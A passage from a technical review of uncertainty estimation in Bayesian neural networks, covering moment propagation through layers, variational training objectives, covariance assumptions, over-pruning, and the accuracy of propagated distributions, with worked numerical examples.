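Dera and colleagues again use the first-order rule for the output softmax. The mean output is the softmax of the mean logits, and the output covariance is $J \Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ is the softmax's Jacobian and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the logits. For two classes, the derivative of the first probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the logits is $p(1-p)$.

Suppose two independent logits have means 2 and 0 and a variance of 2 each, so the gap between them has mean 2 and variance 4. The first-order rule gives the first class a probability of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The 0.88 does not depend on the logits' variance. Averaging the probabilities over many draws from a Gaussian with the gap's mean and variance gives 0.78, because large downward deviations lower the probability more than upward ones can raise it.

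The slope $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1, so the first-order rule can also remove uncertainty in the softmax, giving a confident prediction a small output variance even when its logits are quite uncertain. For a gap with mean 6 and variance 9, the rule gives a probability of 0.998 with a standard deviation of 0.007. But zero is only two standard deviations below the gap's mean, so 2.3% of draws from that Gaussian would favour the other class.

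Other output rules let the variance of the logits change the probabilities. Shekhovtsov and colleagues shrink each gap between logits according to its uncertainty:

$$p_y \approx \left( 1 + \sum_{k \neq y} \exp\left\{ \frac{\mu_k - \mu_y}{\sqrt{(\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_y^2)/(\pi^2/3) + 1}} \right\} \right)^{-1}$$

When the variances are zero, this is the ordinary softmax. For the logits with means 2 and 0, it gives 0.79, close to the true average of 0.78. Wieczorek and colleagues draw samples from the Gaussian over the logits and average their softmax outputs. The sampling adds almost no computing time because it involves only one short vector per image and does not repeat the earlier layers.

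Gast and Roth replace the softmax output with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities. Its mean is the softmax of the mean logits, and its spread grows with an average of the logit variances, weighted towards likely classes. The Dirichlet can therefore give one class a high mean probability and still have a wide spread. When they compare confidences with softmax on CIFAR-10, however, they take the class probabilities from the Dirichlet's mean, which does not depend on the variances of the final logits. The lower confidence they report for misclassified images must therefore come from the training loss or from the effect of variance on the means in earlier layers.

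## How is the distribution over the weights learned?

Training must produce a mean and a variance for every weight, which the layer rules take as input. Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the true posterior. Most methods use a mean-field family, in which all weights are independent.

### The evidence lower bound

The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior measures closeness, but nobody can compute it directly because the posterior is unknown. Bayes' rule gives a way around this:

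$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)] - \text{KL}[q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)]}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}[q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})]$$

The left side is the logarithm of the evidence, the probability that the model and its prior assign to the training labels. The last term is never negative, so the two terms before it form a lower bound on the log evidence, known as the ELBO. Since the log evidence does not depend on $q$, any change in $q$ that raises the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior by the same amount.

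The expected log-likelihood, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)]$, measures how well networks drawn from $q$ explain the training labels. If half of the draws give an image's correct class a probability of 0.98 and the other half give it 0.30, the expected log-likelihood for that image is the average of the two logarithms, −0.61. The average probability is 0.64, and its logarithm is higher, at −0.45. The ELBO therefore penalises disagreement between draws more heavily than the log-likelihood of the averaged prediction would, and the expected log-likelihood on its own would shrink the weight variances towards zero.

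The divergence from the prior, $\text{KL}[q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)]$, prevents that. For one weight with mean $m$, variance $\sigma^2$ and a standard normal prior, it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

The divergence is zero when the weight's distribution equals the prior. The $m^2$ term pulls the mean towards zero, like ordinary weight decay, and the $-\log \sigma^2$ term grows without limit as the variance shrinks. A weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.01 contributes 1.93 to the divergence. The expected log-likelihood is a sum over all training images, but the divergence counts only once, so the variances can become smaller with more data.

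### The Gaussian score for labels

Ordinary classifiers train on the negative log-likelihood of the correct class, also known as cross-entropy. Dera and colleagues replace the softmax probability in it with a Gaussian density. They write the label as a one-hot vector $y$, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and score it under a Gaussian with the propagated mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the softmax output. With $H$ classes, the score for one image is

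$$-\tfrac{H}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_y| - \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (y - \mu_y)$$

The log-determinant term, $-\frac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_y|$, rewards small variances. The inverse-covariance term is a squared error that counts for more in directions where the network has computed a small variance, so it punishes errors made with little uncertainty. Leaving out the constant, the score of a single output with label 1 is:

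| Propagated variance | Score if the mean is 0.9 | Score if the mean is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −45.4 | −1,245 |
| 0.01 | 1.80 | −10.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 1 | −0.005 | −0.125 |

Each column peaks where the variance equals the squared error, at 0.01 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the objective trains the output variance to follow the size of the network's errors. Cross-entropy is 0.105 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.693 for 0.5, regardless of the variance.

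However, the variance that gives the best score includes more than weight uncertainty. Suppose 90% of the images of some kind are labelled "cat" and nothing in the pixels distinguishes them from the rest. A mean of 0.9 is then correct, and the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The score is therefore best at a variance of 0.09 regardless of the size of the training set, although weight uncertainty should disappear as the training set grows.

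Strictly, the objective is also not an ELBO. An ELBO scores each draw of the weights separately and then averages the scores. The Gaussian score uses moments already averaged over the weights, so it is closer to the logarithm of the average prediction, and the objective need not lie below the log evidence. The formula in Dera et al. (2019) still averages over $M$ Monte Carlo samples, but all $M$ terms are identical.

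Deterministic variational inference treats the same moments differently. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, use them to compute the expected log-likelihood itself. Since the label depends on the weights only through the last layer's output, an average over that output can replace the average over all the weights. For a network that predicts one number, with propagated mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ and a separate noise variance $s^2$, the result is

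$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log 2\pi s^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2 + v}{s^2}\right]$$

Here the propagated variance always lowers the score, and a separate parameter represents noise in the labels. Under the Gaussian score of Dera and colleagues, a larger propagated variance can raise the score, because the same variance also has to account for label noise.

The softmax output causes another problem because its entries always sum to 1. The first-order rule therefore produces a covariance matrix with no variance in one direction, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. An implementation must correct the matrix before it can evaluate the formula, for example by adding a small constant to the diagonal. The 2019 version avoids the problem by applying the formula to the output of the last fully connected layer, which fits those scores, rather than the softmax probabilities, to ones and zeros. With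 ten classes, a perfect fit would produce one score of 1 and nine of 0, which a softmax would convert to a probability of only 0.23 for the correct class.

### From correlated kernels to one variance per kernel

Dera and colleagues argue that the mean-field assumption, which uses a fully factorised Gaussian, is restrictive because it treats the elements of a kernel as independent. They instead use a tensor normal distribution, a Gaussian over a three-dimensional array, because a kernel has a height, a width and a depth (the number of input channels).

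A kernel of 3 × 3 weights over 32 channels has 288 weights, and a general covariance matrix for them has 41,616 free entries. The tensor normal distribution reduces this number by building the large matrix from three small ones, one for each dimension:

$$\Sigma = U^{(1)} \otimes U^{(2)} \otimes U^{(3)}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. The covariance of two weights is the product of three entries, one for their rows, one for their columns and one for their channels. If neighbouring rows have a correlation of 0.5 and neighbouring columns 0.2, two diagonally adjacent weights in the same channel have a correlation of 0.1. The weights of a kernel can still be correlated, but the correlations along one dimension have to be the same at every position along the others.

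When they write out the training objective, Dera and colleagues replace each small matrix with a single variance times the identity matrix. The Kronecker product of three such matrices is again a multiple of the identity:

$$\Sigma = \sigma_1^2 I \otimes \sigma_2^2 I \otimes \sigma_3^2 I = (\sigma_1^2 \sigma_2^2 \sigma_3^2)\, I$$

This is an isotropic Gaussian, so all the weights in a kernel have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The trained parameters include three variances per kernel, but the propagated moments and the divergence from the prior depend only on their product. The 2021 paper describes the diagonal covariance as an assumption about the initial distribution, but no trained parameter allows correlations to develop later.

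| Covariance of a 3 × 3 × 32 kernel | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| General | 41,616 |
| Kronecker product of three full matrices | 540 |
| Mean-field, one variance per weight | 288 |
| Isotropic, as trained | 1 |

The trained distribution is therefore more restrictive than the factorised Gaussian it was meant to improve on. All the weights in a kernel share one variance, so the distribution cannot represent the data determining some of them well and others poorly. In the fully connected layer, all the weights leading to one class also share a variance. Sharing variances reduces the number of parameters. In the paper's example of a network with 25,280 weights, the distribution adds 202 parameters, whereas a separate variance for each weight would double the total.

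*Correlated Parameters to Accurately Measure Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Posch and Pilz, 2019) does learn correlations in convolutional networks. It uses one multivariate Gaussian for each layer's weights and another for its biases, and lets each parameter correlate with its neighbours in the list. All neighbouring pairs within a layer have the same correlation, so this also adds only a few parameters. Training uses cross-entropy and one random draw of the weights per step.

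### Sampling weights, units or activations

Drawing weights is the more common way to estimate the expected log-likelihood. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard method, Bayes by Backprop, which gives every weight its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each training step draws a number $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for every weight, sets the weight to $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ and runs the network as usual. The data's contribution to the gradient for $\mu$ is then the ordinary gradient for $w$, and its contribution to the gradient for $\sigma$ is that gradient times $\epsilon$. Shridhar and colleagues extended the method to convolutional kernels under the name Bayes-CNN. Dera and colleagues use both versions as baselines.

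The random draws make the gradients noisy. Wu and colleagues think variational inference had been of so little practical use in neural networks because of this noise and its sensitivity to the prior. Their closed-form objective removes the noise. They also set the prior's variances from the data during training, and report test results at least as good as those from manual tuning. Blundell and colleagues had tried to learn the prior by gradient descent, but this made results worse. The prior has few parameters, so it adapted quickly to the poor weights of early training and then kept the network's weights close to them. Wu and colleagues instead place a further prior on the variances and compute the best values with a formula.

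Dropout also gives a distribution over the weights, because switching off a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero. This distribution has no trained variances. Gal and Ghahramani proposed treating dropout as variational inference, with predictions averaged over several runs with dropout left on at test time. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) discusses weaknesses of this interpretation, including that the training objective is not strictly an ELBO. It also cites a finding by Osband and colleagues that adding duplicates of the training data leaves the predictive distribution unchanged. In a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and weight penalty, the uncertainty does not shrink as the data set grows.

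In *Robust Learning via Ensemble Density Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, Carannante, Dera and colleagues (2021) combine sampling with moment propagation. They keep the exact formulas for convolutional and fully connected layers but sample at each activation function. They draw $N$ vectors from the Gaussian that enters the activation, apply the function to each, and pass only the mean and covariance of the results to the next layer. The method works for any activation function, and the output mean depends on the input variance, which it does not under the first-order rule. Max-pooling and softmax still use the simpler approximations.

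Layers with larger feature maps need more samples. Carannante and colleagues found that about twice as many samples as values in a feature map worked well. For the MNIST handwritten digits, each map has 24 × 24 = 576 values, and they used 1,000 samples. A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ samples has at most $N-1$ directions with any variance, so using far fewer samples would leave out part of the uncertainty. Accuracy and training time both rose with $N$.

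### Over-pruning

A higher ELBO does not guarantee better predictions. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) fitted small networks with 50 hidden units to six regression data sets, using three Gaussian families of increasing flexibility. The most restricted family, with one fixed variance for all weights and another for the biases, gave the most consistently good predictions. Mean-field Gaussians with learned variances came next. Gaussians with full covariance within each layer did worse than mean-field on five of the six data sets, although Trippe and Turner could not use the same noise-reduction technique when training them.

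They traced the weakness of the mean-field fit to units that had stopped working. On a data set of Boston house prices, 39 of the 50 hidden units had an outgoing weight with a distribution concentrated near zero, while their incoming weights had returned to the prior. The divergence term explains this, because a unit whose outgoing weight is zero has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can match the prior exactly and contribute nothing to the divergence. The Boston data have 13 inputs. If each incoming weight had a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, returning all 13 to the prior would reduce the divergence by 13 × 1.93 = 25. Fixing the outgoing weight at zero with a variance of 0.0001 adds only 4.1.

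Poor optimisation did not cause the units to disappear. Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with known weights and started training at those weights, and units still disappeared, though fewer did as the data set grew. With little data, most outgoing weights should have remained uncertain, but the fitted distribution concentrated them near zero. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves a related result for the limit of infinitely many hidden units, where the divergence term pulls every output weight towards zero.

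The isotropic distribution of Dera and colleagues may be less prone to this. To switch off a unit as the mean-field distribution does, it would have to give a very small variance to that unit's outgoing weights alone, which it cannot do because all the weights leading to a class share one variance. The restriction that removes the correlations might therefore also protect the network, as the fixed variances did in the regression experiments.

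### Uncertainty between the data

Mean-field distributions can also miss uncertainty in gaps between groups of training examples. Foong and colleagues proved a limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, and a point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. Under any mean-field Gaussian,

$$\text{Var}[f(r)] \le \text{Var}[f(p)] + \text{Var}[f(q)]$$

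If the network's predictive variance is small at both ends of the line, it must also be small in the middle, even if there was no training data there. The same is true of some other lines. For dropout that leaves the inputs intact, the variance anywhere on a line segment is at most the larger of the variances at its two ends.

The restriction comes from assuming that the weights are independent. With the first layer held fixed, the output variance is a sum of squared ReLU outputs, each multiplied by the variance of its outgoing weight. Each term is convex along any line through the input space, so the variance cannot be higher between two inputs on that line than at both of them. Correlated weights would make this possible by adding covariance terms that can be negative. Because the theorem depends only on the family of distributions, a better optimiser or prior cannot remove the restriction.

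Networks with two or more hidden layers can avoid this limitation in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that mean-field Gaussians over the weights of such networks can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions, but training did not find these solutions. When the data formed two clusters, the fitted standard deviation between them was often about a tenth of that from exact inference in an infinitely wide network, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a distribution with the right uncertainty between the clusters, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, which suggests that the objective is part of the problem.

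Other experiments are more favourable to depth. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a network with three hidden layers showed significant uncertainty in the gap in the training data, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the reference. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the linearised Laplace approximation did far better than mean-field fitting. This older method fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network, using the curvature of the loss. All of this evidence comes from regression problems, most with few inputs. It gives a reason to doubt that a propagated variance will rise on unfamiliar images, but it does not measure how often the variance does rise in a convolutional classifier.

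### Newer optimisers

For years, variational training also cost accuracy on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, largely removed that cost with an optimiser named IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It keeps the mean-field Gaussian and the ELBO but changes how training updates the variances. Each step draws weights $\theta$ from $q$, computes the gradient $\hat{g}$ of the average loss, and estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight:

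$$\hat{h} = \hat{g} \cdot \frac{\theta - m}{\sigma^2}$$

If the gradient tends to be positive when a weight lies above its mean and negative when it lies below, the loss curves upwards around the mean. A running average $h$ of these estimates, with a correction that keeps it positive, then sets the variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(h + \delta)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $\delta$ is the weight decay, which takes the place of the prior. With 50,000 images and $h + \delta = 0.01$, the variance is 0.002. Weights to which the loss is sensitive get a small variance. The same $h$ also scales the step taken by each mean, much as the optimiser Adam scales its steps, and each step takes nearly the same amount of computation as in Adam.

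On ImageNet, a 50-layer ResNet reached 77.5% accuracy when trained with IVON, 76.6% with stochastic gradient descent and 75.2% with AdamW, a variant of Adam. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues compared several methods on the same 20-layer ResNet. IVON reached 92.7%, dropout 91.9% and Bayes by Backprop 91.1%. Gradient descent without a weight distribution reached 91.9%. An ensemble of five separately trained networks did better than all of these, at 93.6%.

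The learned variances improve calibration only if they are used in prediction. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, averaging predictions over 64 weight samples from the IVON distribution gave an expected calibration error of 2.1%. Using only the mean weights from the same training run gave 15.2%, which is worse than the 11.3% of a network trained with gradient descent.

IVON still fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, so the theorem for networks with one hidden layer applies to it too. But Shen and colleagues show a small example in which IVON expresses uncertainty between groups of data. They also report that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation.

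Wieczorek and colleagues take the distribution that IVON has learned by sampling and use moment propagation only at test time, instead of repeated sampling. Dera and colleagues also use propagation during training, so their weights can adapt to the layer rules, including the rules' errors. IVON training never uses these rules, so the weights cannot compensate for the errors. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore add scaling factors for the variance at selected layers and fit them afterwards on held-out data.

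## How accurate is the propagated distribution, and what does it cost?

The standard way to check a propagated distribution is to run the network many times with sampled weights or noisy inputs and compare the distribution of outputs with the propagated one. The two can differ because moment propagation linearises nonlinear layers, drops covariances, treats non-Gaussian quantities as Gaussian and approximates normalisation layers. Several newer methods reduce these errors but usually need more memory or running time.

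### How the errors arise and grow with depth

The first-order rule replaces a curve with a straight line, so its error grows with the input variance. Kuang and Lin consider a unit that computes $\sin(x)$ for a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The tangent at zero has a slope of 1, so the rule gives an output variance of $\sigma^2$. The true output variance is $(1 - e^{-2\sigma^2})/2$, which never exceeds 0.5. The two agree to about 1% at an input variance of 0.01, but at 4 the rule's output variance is about eight times too large.

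In a deep network, each layer adds its own error to the error it receives. Dera and colleagues say they developed a second method alongside the first-order one because of this accumulation. Kuang and Lin proved how quickly the error shrinks as the input noise shrinks. They measure the error as the largest difference between a smooth function's average under the true distribution and its average under the propagated one. Halving the input's standard deviation cuts this difference by a factor of about 16 with exact moments and full covariances, but generally only by about 4 with the first-order rule. The proof covers any fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions such as GELU, but not ReLU. However, the bound on the earlier error grows at every layer by a factor that depends on the weights. If that factor were 2, an error from the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over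 the next ten layers.

Dropping covariances can cause larger errors than linearising. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, tested this on small, fully connected networks that classify iris species from four flower measurements. They kept the weights fixed, added Gaussian noise to the measurements and used the outputs for a million noisy inputs as the ground truth. With four ReLU layers and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, methods that kept only variances gave output standard deviations that were only 1% to 4% of the true values, while methods that kept covariances came within 1% of the true values.

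In the earlier example of 100 copies of one input, a method that ignores the covariances loses 99% of the variance, and the next layer can repeat the loss. Weights of mixed sign reduce this loss. Uncertain weights probably reduce it too, because each unit's own weights add new independent variance, which such a method does count. The iris networks had no variance of this kind, because all of theirs came from the same four inputs.

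Petersen and colleagues also report how far the true and propagated distributions overlap. The overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. For a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the averages over ten networks were:

| ReLU layers | First-order rule with covariances | Exact moments with approximate covariances | First-order rule, variances only | Exact moments, variances only |
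|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| 9 | 0.955 | 0.929 | 0.213 | 0.249 |
| 24 | 0.924 | 0.832 | 0.229 | 0.283 |

Without covariances, the overlap is below one half after one ReLU layer and about a quarter after four. Changing the activation rule has little effect on the overlap by comparison.

Even a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance can have the wrong shape. Kuang and Lin construct an example with two units. The first outputs 2 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise, each with probability one half, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The second switches on only if it receives more than 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 has a 2.3% probability of exceeding 3, so moment propagation gives the second unit a positive mean and variance. Increasing the weight on that unit can make the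 resulting error arbitrarily large.

The iris experiments also show how this error grows with depth. Petersen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian directly to the outputs for 1,000 noisy inputs, without using any layer rules. With a noise standard deviation of 1, its overlap with the true distribution was 0.95 after one ReLU layer, 0.89 after two, 0.79 after four and 0.75 after six. For the deeper networks, using 1,000 inputs instead of 100 hardly changed the result, so most of the remaining gap must come from assuming a Gaussian shape.

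Linearising layer normalisation adds another error. Before the learned scale and shift, the layer's outputs have an average square of 1 for every draw of the inputs, so their squared means and variances should add up to 1 on average. The linearised rule divides by the standard deviation of the input means across units. This makes the squared output means average 1 before the variances are added, so the total is too large. If the input means have a variance of 1 across the units and each unit has a variance of 2.5, the total is about 3.5. A vision transformer with 12 blocks usually has two such layers in each block, so the error occurs more than 20 times. Batch normalisation with stored statistics is linear, so it does not have this problem.

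### Sigma points

Dera and colleagues named their second method unVDP, for unscented variational density propagation. It replaces the tangent at each activation function with a set of sigma points. For a feature map with $d$ values, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the points are

$$\mu + s_i \quad \text{and} \quad \mu - s_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, d$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th row of a matrix square root of $d\,\Sigma$. The method applies the activation function to all $2d$ points and passes the mean and covariance of the results to the next layer. Dera and colleagues state that the moments are correct at least to third order for a Gaussian input, compared with first order for the tangent.

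The earlier ReLU example, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.0624, shows the improvement for a single unit. The two sigma points are 0.35 and −0.15, which the ReLU maps to 0.35 and 0. These outputs have mean 0.175 and variance 0.031. The exact values are 0.158 and 0.032, while the first-order rule gives 0.100 and 0.062.

In a large feature map, the sigma points lie much further from the mean. A 24 × 24 map has 576 values. If they were independent, each sigma point would move one value by $\sqrt{576} = 24$ standard deviations and leave the other 575 at their means. For units like the one in the example, the method would then give a mean of 0.105, almost the same as the first-order rule, but the variance would still be about right. With a mean of −0.1 before the ReLU, it would give a mean of 0.005 and a variance of 0.030, where the exact values are 0.058 and 0.012. Values in real feature maps are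 correlated because all positions share a kernel, which can spread each displacement over many values and make it less extreme. Even then, the stated order of accuracy assumes a smooth function, and a ReLU is not smooth at zero.

Sigma points can also miss a function's variation entirely. Kuang and Lin place three points at $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$ and apply $\sin(\pi x/\alpha)$, which is zero at all three, so the method computes a variance of zero. Dera and colleagues evaluate unVDP by classification accuracy and do not compare its moments with sampled ones, so their results do not show how often such errors occur in a trained network.

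### More accurate covariances

Exact formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU have existed since the 1990s, but the covariance between two ReLU outputs remained a matter of approximation for longer. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, derived a series for it. If $\rho$ is the correlation of two Gaussian inputs $z_i$ and $z_j$, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the exact mean outputs, then

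$$\text{Cov}[g(z_i), g(z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\rho^k}{k!} \left(\sigma_i^k \frac{\partial^k m_i}{\partial \mu_i^k}\right) \left(\sigma_j^k \frac{\partial^k m_j}{\partial \mu_j^k}\right)$$

The formula applies to any activation function that acts on each unit separately and whose mean output has known derivatives. For a ReLU, the first derivative is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that the unit is active. Take two units with mean 0.1, variance 0.0624 and a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance before the ReLU is 0.0312. After the ReLU it is 0.0145. The first term of the series contributes 0.0134, the second 0.0011 and the rest less than 0.0001. The first-order rule leaves the covariance at 0.0312, and a method that keeps only variances sets it to zero.

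Wright and colleagues compared the series with numerical integration for two ReLUs whose inputs had a variance of 1, a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The approximation that Wu and colleagues use in deterministic variational inference had a maximum error of 0.116. One term of the series reduced this to 0.020, and four terms reduced it to 0.0004. The series converges more slowly for strongly correlated units, such as neighbouring positions in a feature map, because each term contains a power of $\rho$.

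The improvement carries over to whole networks. Wright and colleagues passed noisy inputs through randomly initialised convolutional networks and compared the propagated variance with an estimate from 75,000 samples. On average, the sampled variance was 0.7% larger than the propagated one with four layers and 0.9% larger with eight. In a trained convolutional network for MNIST digits, the difference was between 0.1% and 0.9% for every logit. With an older method, which approximates the network itself by a piecewise-linear function, the sampled variances of the MNIST logits were 38% to 73% larger than the propagated ones. All these networks had fixed weights and uncertain inputs. Wright and colleagues replaced the pooling layers with convolutions that skip positions, because their method does not handle pooling directly.

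Kuang and Lin's method uses closed formulas instead of an infinite series and gives the exact mean and covariance for any network with one hidden layer. On random networks with large input variance, it reduced the KL divergence from the best-fitting Gaussian by a median factor of tens to thousands, depending on the comparison method. For a network with a learned distribution over its weights, it reduced the divergence about tenfold compared with an existing deterministic method. In deeper networks, the method still relies on the Gaussian assumption.

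Wright and colleagues found that training with more accurate moments improved predictions only slightly. They fitted Bayesian networks with one hidden layer to nine regression data sets and compared their covariance formula with that of Wu and colleagues. The log-likelihood on test data rose from −2.33 to −2.31 for Boston house prices and fell from −0.23 to −0.25 for the resistance of yachts, both well within the variation between data splits. One possible reason they give is that independent weights limit the benefit of more accurate covariances.

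### Linearising the whole network at once

Stable distribution propagation, the method of Petersen and colleagues, returns to the first-order rule but keeps the covariances. It can do so cheaply because a chain of linear approximations is itself linear. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, the output covariance is

$$\Sigma_y = J\, \Sigma_x\, J^\top$$

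The method doesn't need covariance matrices for the intermediate layers. Computing $J$ takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller, so about ten for a classifier with ten classes. The output mean is the ordinary prediction, so the method also works on networks trained without it. It handles uncertain inputs but treats the weights as fixed. The inputs can also follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The method then propagates a centre and a width instead.

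Petersen and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU, no Gaussian is closer to the true output in total variation distance than the one the first-order rule gives. In the earlier example with mean 0.1, the true output is exactly 0 with probability 0.34 and otherwise follows the original Gaussian above zero. The first-order rule keeps the whole Gaussian, so its only error is to place that 0.34 below zero instead of at zero. If the mean is −0.1, the rule puts all the probability at zero and misplaces the 0.34 that belongs above it. Any Gaussian with nonzero variance would misplace the 0.66 that belongs exactly at zero.

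This optimality does not extend to the mean and variance. Total variation measures how much probability is misplaced, but not how far, so the rule can be optimal and still reduce a true variance of 0.012 to zero. The criterion also favours the first-order rule in the experiments. With four ReLU layers and a noise standard deviation of 1, the rule had an overlap of 0.87 with the true distribution, while a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples had only 0.79, although its mean and covariance were nearly correct. At a noise standard deviation of 1,000, the first-order rule gave an output standard deviation that was too large by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9, and the method of Wu and colleagues gave one that was too small by about the same factor.

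Petersen and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the true and predicted class distributions for noisy images on a larger network, an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. They used 500 images and 5,000 noisy versions of each.

| Noise standard deviation | First-order rule with covariances | First-order rule, variances only | Exact moments, variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 | 0.0211 |
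| 0.05 | 0.0114 | 0.0216 | 0.0243 |
| 0.1 | 0.0367 | 0.0490 | 0.0435 |

The errors are much smaller than in the iris networks, partly because this test checks only which class wins. Weak noise does not change the class for most images, so even a badly wrong variance gives the right answer. The exact-moment rule has an error of 0.02 at the weakest noise, perhaps because it shifts the means of a network trained without it. Petersen and colleagues cite such shifts as a reason moment matching predicts poorly on pretrained networks.

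### Variance-only methods for large models

Full covariances are impractical for large models, so recent methods for these models keep only variances and try to correct the result. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) combines linearised activation functions with Gaussian approximations at the linear layers. It applies this method, known as Streamlining, to vision transformers and the language model GPT-2. As Wieczorek and colleagues describe it, every propagated mean up to the final layer equals the corresponding value in the mean network. Only the variance reflects the weight uncertainty, and a single fitted number rescales that variance before the softmax.

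Wieczorek and colleagues call their method Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). It combines the exact-moment rule for activation functions with their normalisation rule, which is based on the input's expected spread. With the normalisation rule, the variances and squared means add up to 1 again. In the example with a variance of 2.5 per unit, the squared means account for about 0.29 and the variances for about 0.71.

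They tested the normalisation rule on artificial inputs with variances between 0 and 5 and on activations from trained transformers. In both cases, it matched the sampled means and variances more closely than the linearised rule did, and on artificial inputs its advantage grew with the variance. They say the linearised variance is too small, but the smaller divisor in their formula for it would make it too large.

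Better layer rules do not restore the missing covariances, so CVP multiplies the variance by a fitted factor before activation and normalisation layers, where the variance affects the next mean. If dropped covariances typically halve the variance at some layer, a factor of 2 can correct it on average. The same factor applies to all units and images, so it cannot correct errors that differ between them. Wieczorek and colleagues fit these factors on held-out images by minimising the negative log-likelihood, with the weights frozen.

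An ablation study tested which parts matter by removing or replacing one component at a time and averaging the results over six benchmarks. One was a ResNet on ImageNet, two were vision transformers on CIFAR images, and three combined images with text. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, and the coverage at an error rate of at most 1%.

| Version | AURC | Coverage at 1% error |
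|---|---|---|
| CVP | 6.20 | 28.7% |
| CVP with linearised normalisation | 6.34 | 26.0% |
| CVP with first-order activation rule | 6.29 | 28.2% |
| CVP with one factor, at the output | 6.48 | 26.4% |
| CVP without fitted factors | 6.46 | 27.3% |
| Streamlining | 6.39 | 25.7% |
| Streamlining with factors at several layers | 6.35 | 26.8% |

The factors at separate layers made the largest difference to the AURC. Without them, CVP had a worse AURC than Streamlining, although its coverage at 1% error was better. The AURC was probably worse because a wrong variance can shift the means under the exact rules but not under the linearised ones. More accurate formulas for single layers can therefore make the overall ranking worse if their input variances are wrong.

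The fitted factors also change what the output variance means. The factor at the logits exceeded 100 for one image-and-text model and was below 0.1 for another. Because the fit uses the correct labels, CVP can give better predictions than sampling from the same weights, even if it does not reproduce the sampled distribution. The results support using CVP to obtain useful confidence estimates, but they do not show that its raw variances are accurate.

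### The exact distribution for one layer

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge et al., 2026) avoids the Gaussian assumption for networks with one Bayesian ReLU layer. It propagates the characteristic function of each quantity instead of its moments. The characteristic function of a random variable $X$ is $\varphi_X(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit, and it determines the whole distribution of $X$. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, which makes linear layers simple.

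The calculation starts with a fixed input and independent random weights. The characteristic function of each unit's input is a product of the weights' characteristic functions. The Hilbert transform, an integral formula, then accounts for the ReLU. For Gaussian weights, the result has a closed form with one term for the probability that the unit outputs zero and another for the positive half of the Gaussian. The units are independent because each has its own weights, so another product gives the characteristic function of the network's output. A Fourier transform converts this to a probability density if one is needed.

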